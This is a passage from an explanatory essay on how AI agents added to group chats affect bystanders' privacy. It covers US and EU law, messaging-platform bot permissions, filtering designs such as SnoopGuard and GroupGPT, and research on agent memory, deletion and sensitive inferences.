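A plaintiff must show a concrete injury before a federal court will consider a privacy claim. This requirement, called standing, is especially hard to meet for bystanders who can't see what an agent has done.

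In *Thele v. Google*, users alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal data that Gemini had accessed or used. Wen, on the Inside Class Actions blog, summarises the principle as a difference between what an AI tool could do and what it did. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

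The Otter plaintiffs succeeded on the same issue five weeks later. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), Lee found a plausible injury from the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent. The two decisions are compatible because the Otter plaintiffs described what had happened to their conversations.

Standing requirements limit the effect of the capability test. A provider's ability to reuse data may make it a separate listener, but that ability alone doesn't show that the provider has injured anyone. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that the Ninth Circuit's August 2025 decision in *Popa v. Microsoft* pushed the law in the opposite direction from *Ambriz*. State courts can be less strict about standing, so "collapse" seems too strong.

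In *Thele*, the judge refused to consider an order against Google partly because the plaintiffs could turn the feature off. That reasoning would apply poorly to Ben, who can't turn off Ana's agent and may not know it exists.

### The household exemption in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to saved messages as well as live calls. It generally requires the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, to have one of several legal grounds for the processing. But it exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity", which probably covers Ana when she uses an agent to plan a holiday with friends. The regulation's introductory text lists correspondence and social networking among the activities that can qualify.

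The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put up web pages about fellow parish workers, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The court held that this was health data and that the exemption didn't apply, because publishing it on the internet made it accessible to an indefinite number of people. Ana would have the same problem if her agent posted about Ben's epilepsy on a public travel blog, which is very different from telling seven friends.

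In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man installed a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family and home. It also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The court held that the exemption for purely personal activity did not cover this filming, because the camera pointed from his private property into a public space. It noted that he might still have a legitimate interest in protecting his family, so losing the exemption did not automatically make the camera illegal.

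Both cases concerned the GDPR's predecessor, which had almost the same exemption. For an ordinary private trip, I don't expect Ana's agent to count as pointing outwards just because it sends her friends' words to a company, since people routinely use outside companies for private email and photos. The exemption would be much less likely to apply if Ana were selling the trip to customers or using the agent in a work channel.

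The exemption does not extend to the provider. Under the same introductory text, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. Ana may therefore have no duties to Ben under this law even though the company running her agent has several.

In a workplace, the employer would normally be the controller and the provider would be its processor, which may use the data only on the employer's instructions. A processor that starts deciding for itself why to use the data becomes a controller for that use. This resembles the extension test, except that the use can still be legal after the change of role, though the provider needs its own legal ground for it.

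### Finding a legal basis for Ben's data

Ana's consent is an obvious legal ground for using her data, but she can't consent for Ben. Her contract with the provider doesn't justify using Ben's data either, because the contract ground covers only processing needed for a contract with the person whose data it is. The most plausible remaining ground is legitimate interests. The provider must identify a legitimate interest, either its own or Ana's, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that Ben's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

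Using Chloe's travel dates would probably meet all three, for much the same reasons that it fits the chat's own norms. Reading all 2,000 messages to find those dates is harder to justify as necessary if a narrower search would work. Training a model on the messages is harder still to justify, because it doesn't help Chloe with the trip and she probably didn't expect it.

Ben's message is also subject to a stricter rule because it reveals his epilepsy. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not an exception. Explicit consent is, but nobody has asked Ben for it. Another exception covers data that a person has clearly made public, but Ben has not done that by telling seven friends. A third allows processing to protect someone's life when that person is physically unable to consent, which would apply during a seizure but not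 to a flight search.

The problem may extend beyond his one message. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. Read strictly, this could make it unlawful for a provider to take in the whole chat unless an exception applies. A provider might cite a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the court applied the prohibition within the limits of the operator's responsibilities and powers, after a request from the person concerned. It is unclear which approach a court would take to an agent, but both give providers a reason to filter out health information before it leaves Ana's device.

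Regulators have so far offered more general advice. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can sometimes justify developing and using AI models, but insisted on assessing each case, including what people could reasonably expect. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned in a January 2026 report on agentic AI about purposes that are too broad, agents that process more information than a task requires, and unintended inferences about sensitive matters. All three warnings apply to Ana's agent, but neither document sets out rules for private group chats.

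### How a provider could inform bystanders

When a controller gets someone's data from another source, the GDPR normally requires it to tell that person within a month, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data on. The notice must explain who has the data, what it is for and what rights the person has, including the right to object when the legal ground is legitimate interests.

The provider of a private assistant may know Ben only as a first name in Ana's messages. To contact him, it might have to collect more information about him, which would work against his privacy. The law allows an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must still take appropriate protective measures, such as publishing what it would have told them. A page on the provider's website would be of little use to Ben if he doesn't know which provider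 Ana uses.

This exception is much less convincing for an agent that can write in the chat. Before reading anything, it could post a short notice with a link that lets each member object. A private assistant could draft the same notice for Ana to send. The notice would reach all seven bystanders with almost no effort, though it wouldn't reach the absent sister.

### What legality says about the ethical question

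American law is more likely to require Ben's consent when an agent transcribes a ten-minute call about flights than when it searches years of saved messages, even though the search can reveal far more about him. Legislators were trying to stop people from tapping telephone lines, and that history explains the difference better than any judgement about which agent is more intrusive.

Europe's household exemption doesn't imply moral approval either. There are good reasons to keep regulators out of friendships, partly because an official investigation into a holiday chat would itself invade privacy. But Ana may still treat Ben badly by letting a company store his diagnosis. Similarly, a court that dismisses a case because the plaintiff can't show an injury has not decided that the practice was acceptable.

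A recording can be illegal without being a serious wrong. If a friend who is hard of hearing turns on live captions during a call in California and forgets to mention it, she might be breaking the law, depending on how the captions work. Most people on the call would probably forgive her as soon as they found out. She should still tell them, since that takes little effort and lets them decide what to say.

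Two ideas from the law are still useful outside court. In *Ribas*, the court distinguished having a hidden listener from trusting a friend who may later repeat what she heard. The dispute over the two tests also raises the question of whether a company can use a conversation for itself, which matters to Ben even if he doesn't mind Ana having help. Laws can shape expectations too, so someone in California may reasonably assume that a friend would mention a recording.

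Most of these rules concern listening and data use, and they leave other questions about agents open. The Jerusalem Post asks whether the user who sent a reply or the company whose model wrote it would be responsible if the AI had misread an old message and the reply caused harm. The wiretapping laws also give Chloe little help in the text chat, where Ana's agent can probably search Chloe's old messages without her consent. If the friends move to a confidential call in California, Chloe can refuse to let Ana record it.

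## Limiting what the agent can read

The law rarely stops Ana's agent from searching a text chat, so the messaging app's rules often determine how much the agent can read. Limiting what it can read also limits what it can later store or disclose, but the agent can't use the withheld messages to help anyone.

### What the platforms allow

According to *Bots*, Telegram's introduction for developers, a user has to add a bot, such as an AI agent, to a group before it can take part. By default, Telegram then puts the bot in "privacy mode", a form of mention-only access. The bot receives only automatic notices about the group, commands meant for it and replies to its own messages. Anyone can check its setting in the list of members.

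However, the bot's developer can turn privacy mode off, and a bot that joins as an administrator receives every message even when it is on. *Adding Your Bot to Telegram Groups* (2026), a guide from the agent-hosting company Agento, lists disabling privacy mode as the first step. In *Bots can Snoop* (2024), Chou, Lin and colleagues found that 718 of 1,577 bots (45.5%) in Telegram data from 2015 to 2019 had it disabled. The data came from public channels, so the share in private groups may differ.

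Telegram also has a narrower option called Guest Mode, in which people can mention a bot without adding it to the group. The bot receives the message that mentions it and can reply once, but gets no message history or member list. If that message is a reply, the bot also receives the message being replied to. Ana could therefore give the agent Ben's old message about his epilepsy by replying to it and mentioning the agent. Mention-only access keeps an agent from collecting messages by itself, but a member can still share someone else's message with it.

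Chou and colleagues tested other services in 2024 by creating bots and checking what reached them. Discord required bots to get approval before they could read messages that didn't address them. It reviewed these requests manually and checked, among other things, whether the developer had a privacy policy. This review may keep out careless developers, but it gives the people in a group no say. The review also seems to have been badly needed. In a 2022 study that Chou and colleagues cite, Edu and colleagues examined over 15,000 Discord bots and found that more than 40% asked for access to message history, while fewer than 5% offered a privacy policy.

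LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan and Taiwan, let a bot in a group chat read every message and see who had written it, just as a human member could. LINE also switched off end-to-end encryption for the whole group when a bot joined, so one person's decision to add a bot reduced everyone's protection.

On WhatsApp, members can ask Meta AI a question in the chat by typing @Meta AI, and everyone sees the question and the answer. Maldita.es' *Es falso que la IA de Meta pueda acceder a "todos" tus* (2026), a Spanish fact-check, explains that Meta AI can read only messages that mention it or that someone shares with it. Factly, an Indian fact-checking site, found the same rule in WhatsApp's help pages, which also state that Meta AI can't see members' contact details. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reported in September that @Meta AI mentions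 had stopped working for some users, but WhatsApp had not confirmed any change.

A member can share much more than a single message with Meta AI. WhatsApp's private summaries already let one member have Meta AI read every message they have missed. TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) describes a feature, in testing since the summer, that opens a private panel beside a conversation, where Meta AI can summarise recent messages, suggest replies and answer questions about what people have said. Like the summaries, Side Chat uses Meta's Private Processing system and is invisible to the other members. Meta also sends the connection through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta.

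| Agent | Who brings it in | What it can read | Earlier messages | What the others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot in privacy mode | A user adds it | Commands and replies meant for it | No | The bot and its setting, in the member list |
| Telegram bot without privacy mode | A user adds it | Every new message | No | The same |
| Telegram guest bot | Anyone who mentions it | The message that mentions it | Only one that the member replies to | The mention and the reply |
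| Discord bot (2024) | Usually an administrator | Mentions, or everything with Discord's approval | With permission | The bot, as a member |
| LINE bot (2024) | A member | Every new message and its sender | No | The bot, as a member |
| @Meta AI on WhatsApp | Any member | Messages that mention it or that a member shares | Only if a member shares them | The question and the answer |
| WhatsApp Side Chat | Any member who has the feature | The context of the conversation | Yes, at least recent ones | Nothing |

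### Advanced Chat Privacy

WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting restricts what members of a chat can do with AI. According to WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025), it stops them from exporting the chat, automatically downloading photos and other media to their phones, and using its messages for AI features. That description should also cover Side Chat, although WhatsApp wrote it a year before testing of Side Chat began. EFF and Maldita.es both point out that a viral message is wrong to warn users that AI will read all their chats unless they turn the setting on.

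The setting is off by default and applies to one chat at a time. Any member can switch it on or off unless an administrator has restricted the group's settings, and the chat displays a notice when they do. Chloe could therefore block Meta AI without asking anyone, which is closer to a veto than anything the other services offer her. But Ana could unblock it right away, and the notice would draw attention to a disagreement that Chloe wanted to avoid.

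An administrator can end this back-and-forth by allowing only administrators to edit group settings. This also stops members from changing other settings, such as how long disappearing messages last. The restriction protects Chloe only if the administrator agrees with her. EFF notes that one-to-one chats have no such restriction, so the two people have to agree.

The setting also applies to every member and every message. If Chloe switches it on to keep Meta AI away from her own messages, the friend with the screen reader loses her summaries of everyone else's. WhatsApp recommends the setting for groups whose members don't all know each other well but discuss something sensitive, such as a health support group. A complete block makes sense there, but it is more than is needed to protect one message about epilepsy among 2,000 others, most of them probably harmless.

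Advanced Chat Privacy can't stop anyone from taking screenshots, and it may encourage some people to take them. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* quotes WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, saying that people shouldn't have to screenshot a conversation and upload it to a regular chatbot to get a summary. The concern is reasonable, although Cathcart was promoting WhatsApp's own features. If Ana can't use a summary that Meta is unable to read, she may paste the same messages into a service that keeps them.

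### Sending a bot only the messages it needs

Many bots need very little of what they can read. Chou and colleagues examined the code of a Discord bot that answered messages beginning with "?go" by posting links to programming tutorials. Of the 246,685 messages users sent, only 580 (0.24%) began that way. The bot appears to have had access to all the others, including one in which somebody had accidentally pasted an email address. Since January 2022 it has received only registered commands, and users lost nothing from the change.

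Telegram and Discord filter messages on their own servers, which requires the companies to have access to the text. A service with end-to-end encryption can't work this way. Chou and colleagues therefore designed SnoopGuard, a group-messaging protocol that filters messages on the sender's device:

1. The bot's developer publishes an encryption key and a signed rule, called a trigger function. The rule gives 1 for a message the bot should receive and 0 for any other.
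2. When a member adds the bot, every other member's device receives a notification, downloads the key and the rule, and checks the signature.
3. When Ben writes a message, his device encrypts it with a fresh key and applies the rule.
4. If the result is 1, his device attaches a copy of the message key that only the bot can unlock. If the result is 0, it attaches nothing for the bot.
5. The encrypted message goes to everyone, but the bot can't read it without the key.

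SnoopGuard can also hide who wrote a message. In many encrypted groups, the data that updates the keys identifies the sender. SnoopGuard shows the bot only a key belonging to the members as a whole, so the bot can tell that one of them wrote the message but not which one. If a bot has to tell people apart, for example to catch a spammer, members can use temporary pseudonyms, which make it harder to follow someone from group to group. In the Telegram data, 2.64% of users had encountered the same bot in more than one group.

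If the underlying encryption is secure, receiving one message doesn't help the agent decrypt the messages before or after it. A thief who steals a member's key can't use it to read earlier messages, and the group becomes secure again after a member makes an update that the thief doesn't control. The agent also wouldn't be able to read the 2,000 messages sent before it arrived. But the protocol hides only technical information about the sender. If Ana answers a message with "Thanks, Ben", the agent can probably work out that Ben wrote the message.

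These protections take little time. For n members and m bots, the work of sending a message grows in proportion to log n + m, so extra members add very little and each extra bot adds a small fixed amount. On a Mac mini, a message took about 20 milliseconds to reach 50 members and ten bots with the protocol behind large Signal and WhatsApp groups, and about 30 with MLS, a newer standard. Adding a bot to a group of 50 took about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 30 if the bot joined as an ordinary member. Phones may be slower, but these times could increase a lot before anyone would notice a delay.

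Writing a good rule would be harder. A device can easily recognise "?go", but deciding whether a message concerns the trip requires some understanding of the conversation. The bot's developer also writes the rule, and could make it always give 1. Chou and colleagues suggest that a rule could instead be a checkbox asking for permission. Ben could tick the box for his travel dates and leave it blank when he mentions his health. This would give him control over his own words, though few people would keep ticking boxes through hundreds of messages.

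Keybase, an encrypted messaging service, implemented part of this design. It used separate keys to give bots only the messages that mentioned them or matched certain patterns, but the bots could still see who had written each message.

### Removing private details before a larger model reads the chat

Mention-only access and trigger functions don't suit an agent that has to follow the whole discussion. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGPT*, describe an assistant that reads everything but passes only an edited version to a large model in the cloud. It works in four steps:

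1. Software converts images, videos and voice messages into text.
2. A small language model reads the latest 20 messages and decides whether the assistant should speak, and for what reason.
3. At the same time, a second small model checks each new message for identifying details and rewrites them in more general terms.
4. If the first model decides that the assistant should speak, the large model, GPT-4o, receives up to 50 edited messages and writes the reply.

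Most of the evidence concerns usefulness. With the consent of everyone in each group, Shen and colleagues collected nearly 50 group chats and divided them into 2,500 segments, using 2,000 to train the small model and 500 for testing. The small model correctly judged whether to speak 83.4% of the time, close to the human evaluators' 86.4%. GPT-4o scored 58.0%, but the small model had an advantage because it had been trained on segments that the researchers deliberately labelled to favour speaking too often over missing a chance to speak.

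GPT-4 also gave 300 of GroupGPT's replies an average rating of 4.72 out of 5. Shen and colleagues built a simpler assistant for comparison, which used only a large model, but they don't report ratings for it, so the ratings don't show whether editing the messages made the replies worse. GroupGPT used about a third as much text input as the simpler assistant but took 4.4 seconds to respond instead of 1.4.

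The evidence on privacy comes from a study of 30 people. They talked in groups of five until each group had written at least 300 messages, then all joined one chat for another 1,500. In a questionnaire afterwards, 84% felt that the rewriting had removed most private information, and 88% agreed that it had preserved their meaning. These figures reflect opinions, and the researchers did not measure how many private details the rewriting missed. A better test would be to plant known facts in the messages and check whether someone could recover them from the edited version.

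Some details would probably get through. The second model edits each message separately, so it might leave in several harmless remarks that together reveal Ben's illness. Images and voice messages also need converting before they can be edited. Shen and colleagues list no local graphics memory for the conversion software or GPT-4o, which suggests the original recordings went to outside services.

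The small models still read the full conversation, so everyone has to trust whoever runs them. In the study, the models ran on two graphics cards and used 18.4 gigabytes of memory, far too much for Ana's phone. Editing can also remove a detail that the agent needs. If "I have epilepsy" becomes "I have a health condition", GPT-4o has no particular reason to avoid a club with strobe lights. Rewriting it as "I need to avoid flashing lights and lost sleep" would be more useful for planning but would reveal more about Ben.

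### The trip under three kinds of access

Suppose the eight friends write 200 more messages after Ana's agent joins and address 15 of them to it. Before it joined, five of the friends, including Chloe, had mentioned weekends when they can't travel. Two others mention theirs later in messages not addressed to the agent, and Ana tells it hers directly.

| | Mention-only access | Access from joining | Full access |
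|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the agent can read | 15 | 200 | 2,200 |
| People whose dates it knows | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben's message about epilepsy | Missed | Missed | Read |
| Messages about the sister's divorce | Missed | Missed | Read |
| Summary for the friend with the screen reader | Not possible | New messages only | Possible |

The missing dates make it much harder to pick a weekend that suits everyone. Suppose each person is unavailable for a quarter of the possible weekends, independently of the others. If the agent has access from joining and picks a weekend that suits the three people it knows about, that weekend has only a 24% chance of suiting the other five (0.75 to the power of 5). Under mention-only access, Ana's choice of weekend has a 13% chance of suiting the other seven.

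But the agent can post "Which weekends can't you do?" If the other seven reply to that message, it gets everyone's dates without reading anything else. Telegram's privacy mode allows this, and Telegram recommends prompting people to reply instead of switching the mode off. This takes a few minutes of seven people's time. If Chloe doesn't answer because she dislikes the agent, it should tell Ana that Chloe's dates are missing instead of assuming Chloe is free.

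Asking could work better for Ben than giving the agent full access. If the agent asks whether there is anything it should avoid, he can write "no night flights or strobe lights" without naming his illness. He also knows better than the agent which precautions he needs. If he would rather not answer in front of the others, Telegram bots can accept commands that other group members can't see.

Letting the agent read only messages sent after it joins gives limited protection. It stops the agent from reading what people wrote before they knew about it, which is a considerable benefit to Ben and the sister. But the agent reads every message from then on, and people may forget that it is there. It can also misunderstand references to the past. If someone writes "same place as last year, but not the week Chloe said", the agent doesn't know the place or the week. The friends would have to repeat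 themselves or paste in old messages, which would let the agent read parts of the earlier conversation.

Asking questions can't replace a summary, however. The friend with the screen reader wants to know what everyone has said and may not know which questions to ask, so she needs an agent that can read all the messages she has missed. Ana's agent could have mention-only access for planning, while another agent with broader but temporary access summarises the chat for her friend.

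### Assistants on a member's own device

All these limits work only if the agent gets its messages through the platform or through software designed to restrict it. Ana's private assistant can instead read the copies that the platform has already delivered to her, as ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin does on a Mac. Other assistants can read what is on the screen, so a Telegram bot could stay in privacy mode while a different program on Ana's computer reads the same group. Because a private assistant isn't a Discord bot, it doesn't need Discord's bot approval either.

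SnoopGuard has the same gap. In their security analysis, Chou and colleagues assume that no member colludes with a bot, because a member who did could give the bot everything. Ana wouldn't think of installing an assistant as collusion, but the effect on Ben's message would be the same. GroupGPT's editing would help Ben only if the provider of Ana's assistant chose to use something like it.

A platform may also struggle to recognise an agent that uses a member's account. Chou and colleagues found that in 2024 WhatsApp and Signal did not officially support bots in groups, but some developers got around this with automated accounts that behaved like ordinary users. These accounts had full access to messages and senders' identities. Telegram has an official alternative called Secretary Mode, which lets someone connect a bot to their own account and choose which chats it can access. Telegram can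 enforce those limits, but the account's owner sets them, not the people who write to the owner.

A messaging app can make private assistants harder to use, as Signal does by trying to block software that reads the screen. But the app has to take care not to block screen readers for blind people, which rely on similar access. An app could also let Ben mark a message as closed to agents, but the mark would protect him only if the provider of Ana's assistant respected it.

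## What the agent retains and infers about other members

If Ben learned that Ana's agent had read his message about epilepsy, he could delete it. That would remove the message from the group's messaging apps, but not necessarily from the agent. Some people in the bot survey assumed that deleting a message would do both. Even if it did, the agent might work out the same fact from Ana's email and calendar.

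### Where a message can persist

Suppose Ana asks for a club in Lisbon, and her agent finds Ben's message while searching the chat. Traces of the message may end up in five places:

| Place | What it might hold | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Current context (the text the model is working from) | Ben's message, word for word | End the task or start a new conversation |
| Summary | "One traveller must avoid strobe lights" | Write a new summary without his message |
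| Long-term memory | "Ben has epilepsy" | Find and delete the entry and its place in the search index |
| Logs | The text sent to the model, and the agent's web searches | Ask the provider, and any website that received a search |
| Training data | The whole conversation, if the provider trains on it | Delete it before training, or else retrain or alter the model |

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that an agent can leak sensitive information through its intermediate steps as well as its answer. Ana may see only the name of a club, but a search engine may have received the words "Lisbon clubs without strobe lights", and deleting Ben's message doesn't delete that copy.

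Memory systems often also store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that help software find passages with similar meanings. Lahjouji and Colaco note that attackers can convert embeddings back into text, so a provider that deletes Ben's sentence should delete its embedding as well.

A messaging app could notify the agent that Ben had deleted message 417. To act on this, the agent's software would need a record of which summaries and memories came from that message. If it had stored only "Ben has epilepsy", without the source, it couldn't determine whether to delete that entry.

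### Asking an agent to forget

*GateMem* (2026) tests whether an agent with several principals can properly manage a memory they share. It contains 91 simulated conversations in hospital, office, education and household settings, averaging 13 people and 223 turns each. As a conversation goes on, people add facts, change who may know them, and ask the agent to forget some of them.

The researchers interrupt these conversations at 2,218 points to question the agent, which has the asker's identity and the access rules. About a third of the questions come from people entitled to an answer, another third come from people who aren't, and the rest are attempts to recover information the agent should have forgotten.

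The researchers tested six models with seven kinds of memory. The simplest gives the model the whole conversation so far along with each question. The table shows how this memory performed in the household conversations, which are the most like the trip.

| Model | Answered legitimate questions | Failed on access control | Failed to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-V4-Pro | 85.3% | 17.9% | 2.2% |
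| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.8% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 65.8% | 29.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% |

The overall score is the product of the three success rates, so an agent can't make up for leaking secrets by being helpful. Deepseek-V4-Pro has the best overall score in this setting, at 68.5% (0.853 × 0.821 × 0.978).

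An agent that refused a question about deleted information, when it should have said it had no memory of it, failed even if it revealed nothing. The conversations are artificial, and GPT-4o marked the responses, although its results differed from those of human markers by at most 1.04 percentage points on a sample. Newer models may do better.

Searching the history for relevant passages uses fewer tokens than supplying all of it, but it often caused more failures to forget. With Deepseek-V4-Pro, these failures rose from 2.2% to 12.0% in households and from 10.0% to 33.9% in education. A likely reason is that a search can find the original fact but miss the later request to forget it. Filtering the results by who was asking made many other combinations of model and setting safer, but with Deepseek-V4-Pro in households, both failure rates were slightly higher than with plain search.

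The method that usually scored best on forgetting therefore kept everything, including the deleted fact, and relied on the model to follow the deletion request. *GateMem* measures only whether the agent reveals the information again, and explicitly doesn't certify its deletion from databases, indexes, caches or summaries. An agent that follows the request would keep Ben's health information from a friend who asks about it, but someone who broke into the provider's servers could still find it.

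An agent that agrees to forget a fact but keeps the message can also still reveal it. Models often did so when someone asked them to confirm the fact with a yes or no. If Chloe asks, "Did Ben want you to forget that he has epilepsy?", the agent might say yes. It would have nothing to confirm if it had erased both the message and Ben's request.

### When one person's instructions affect another

Shared memory can cause problems even if nobody asks for anything private. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent applies one person's instructions to somebody else. They wrote 34 instructions that made sense for one user, such as treating "last year" as the past twelve months, and paired each with up to three related tasks for another user. The agent could do all of these tasks correctly without the instruction in its memory.

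The agents ran on GPT-4o. Some answered questions about two hospital databases, and others worked in a simulated Slack workspace. The earlier instruction changed the later result in 57% of the Slack runs and in 60% and 71% of the runs with the two databases. In one Slack case, a user accepted that the main channel was only for official announcements. When another user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it chose a different channel, which halved the survey's reach.

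Yang and colleagues designed the instructions to conflict with later tasks, so these rates don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. But the errors can be hard to notice. With one of the databases, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers.

Suppose Ben tells a shared agent to leave out night flights. A month later, Chloe asks it for the cheapest flight to Rome, and it leaves out a cheaper night flight. If she asks why, an honest answer may reveal that the instruction came from Ben. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical in which one student tells a lab's agent about a Friday afternoon medical appointment and another student then asks who is free on Friday.

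Yang and colleagues had a language model remove personal preferences and local rules before the agent stored anything. In Slack, this reduced the rate from 57% to 6%. With the databases, the rate fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the agent had also stored program code that still applied those rules.

To properly delete what it holds about a member, an agent also has to delete what it made from that member's words. If Ana's agent saved a flight search that excludes departures after 9 p.m. on Ben's instruction, the search will still exclude those flights after the agent has deleted every sentence about him.

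### A memory that records who contributed what

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a shared memory in which software enforces permissions. Each person has a private store, and there is also a shared one. The system keeps an up-to-date list of which agents each person may use and which sources each agent may read. It handles a request roughly as follows:

1. It looks up the current permissions of the person asking.
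2. It finds the stored memories that those permissions allow, and gives the relevant ones to the agent.
3. The agent answers, using any other sources it may read.
4. A language model turns the exchange into new memories. It puts what is useful to that person in their private store, and general knowledge, without personal details, in the shared store.
5. The system attaches a permanent record to each memory of when it arose, who contributed it, and which agents and sources produced it.

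In the second step, the system applies a precise rule. Let A(m) be the agents that helped to create memory m, and R(m) the sources they used. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may currently use, and R(a, t) is the set of sources the agent may currently read. The user must have access to every agent that contributed to the memory, and the agent must have access to every source that contributed to it. The system checks these permissions each time, so withdrawing one also affects old memories.

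Rezazadeh and colleagues gradually granted and then withdrew permissions in a test with five users, five agents and 100 science questions. Accuracy rose and fell with the permissions, and users reached only the agents and sources they were allowed to use. In a separate test on news articles, sharing memory reduced the use of outside sources by up to 61%, because agents could reuse what they had found for other users.

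The rule has no condition on who contributed a memory, so if Ana and Ben use the same agent, the separate private stores have to keep Ben's private memories from Ana. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with simulated users in which either separating the stores or checking each entry's owner stopped one user's memories from reaching another. *AIM* (2026) similarly makes private memories unreachable in the search index, so keeping them private doesn't depend on a model withholding them.

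These controls work only if the software classifies each memory correctly. Removing all personal details from the shared store would make it nearly useless for the trip, since it would lose the fact that Chloe can't travel from June 12 to 14. The system allows other storage rules, so the friends could share dates but not health information.

### Ben leaves the chat

Suppose the eight friends share an agent with this kind of memory, and that they have allowed it to keep travel needs in the shared store. Ben then leaves the chat and asks for his information to be removed. The shared store holds three memories about him, and there are three things the group could do:

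| Memory | End Ben's access to the agent | Delete what Ben contributed | Stop the agent using Ben's messages as a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No night flights for Ben", which he told the agent directly | Remains | Deleted | Remains |
| A summary of everyone's needs, made for Ana from all eight members' messages | Remains | Remains | Hidden |
| "Ben has epilepsy", which Ana told the agent | Remains | Remains | Remains |

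Ending Ben's access when he leaves does not protect him, because the other seven members can still use every memory about him. It might even leave him worse off, since he can no longer ask the agent what information it has about him.

The third option works only if the system treats each member's messages as a separate source. The summary then fails the read rule because one of its sources, Ben's messages, is no longer available. This also hides the other seven people's needs until the agent makes a new summary without his messages. Someone would have to delete the old summary separately, because it is still in storage.

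Deleting Ben's contributions or withdrawing his messages does not affect what Ana told the agent about him. The system recorded Ana as the contributor of that memory, so to find it, the system would also need a record that the memory is about Ben.

Summaries of summaries make it harder to find everything based on Ben's message about epilepsy, because a memory such as "book the early flight" doesn't show that it came from that message. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), each memory lists the earlier memories it came from, so software can follow the chain from Ben's message to everything based on it.

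Merging similar memories can also make a person's information harder to withdraw. *Agentsensus* (2026) describes a shared memory for software characters in simulated stories. When a language model classifies two memories as equivalent, the system keeps the shorter text and lists the owners of both. If Ben and Ana had each told such a system about Ben's epilepsy, it might hold one memory with two owners. Removing Ben as an owner would leave the text available to Ana.

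What the group should delete depends partly on whether Ben is still coming on the trip. If he isn't, the agent has no use for his health information, though it may need his name and payment details until a refund arrives. If he is, the friends could delete the diagnosis and keep only the precautions he wants them to keep. His friends will still remember that he has epilepsy, but he can reasonably ask them not to store it in software.

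### Conclusions from one member's archive

A private assistant can learn about Ben's condition even if no single message states it. Chen and colleagues describe how personal agents with access to messages, email, calendars and documents can combine scattered information about people in the user's social network.

An example shows how weak clues add up. Suppose 1% of the people Ana knows have epilepsy. Her messages show that Ben doesn't drive, her email shows that he turned down a night flight, and her calendar shows that she once took him to a neurology clinic. Assume these clues are 5, 3 and 20 times as likely for someone with epilepsy as for someone without it.

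| What the agent has seen | Probability that Ben has epilepsy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| He doesn't drive | 5% |
| He turned down a night flight | 3% |
| He visited a neurology clinic | 17% |
| All three | 75% |

With all three clues, the odds that Ben has epilepsy are 1/99 × 5 × 3 × 20, or about 3 to 1 (75%). This calculation treats the clues as independent once we know whether Ben has epilepsy. They probably aren't, because severe migraines could also explain all three, so 75% is likely too high. An agent that stores "Ben has epilepsy" as a fact hides that uncertainty.

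Even if 75% of such conclusions were right, one in four would be false. A false conclusion can be harder for Ben to remove than a true one, because he never wrote a message he could delete and may never hear about the conclusion. The agent could also make a false conclusion look better supported. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites research in which agents took personal attributes for granted in their replies, and users' answers then reinforced the stored profile. If the agent says, "I've avoided night flights because of Ben's epilepsy", and Ana replies, "Great, thanks", the agent might count her reply as confirmation.

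The agent could make similar guesses about the friends' finances. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of ChatGPT inferring a user's income from a question about vacation planning, and studies how people react to inferences about themselves. Chloe's case is worse in one respect, because the agent could estimate her income from her messages to Ana even if she had never used ChatGPT.

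Few of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed concern people in Chloe's position, so it is unclear how often agents draw such conclusions or how accurate those conclusions are.

Checking each piece of information separately won't prevent this. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) finds that in systems of several agents, someone can combine individually harmless answers to recover sensitive information. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything made from that data. A conclusion based on Ben's messages would then carry his label, and a rule could stop the agent from storing the conclusion or sending it to a hotel.

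Topic labels may not catch sensitive inferences. An agent could draw a conclusion about someone's health from clues labelled "transport", "flights" and "calendar", so it would have to check the conclusion as well as the labels. A simpler precaution is to store what people have said about their plans and discard guesses about their reasons. For example, the agent can book Ben's ticket knowing only that he prefers day flights.

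### Keeping records in order to delete them

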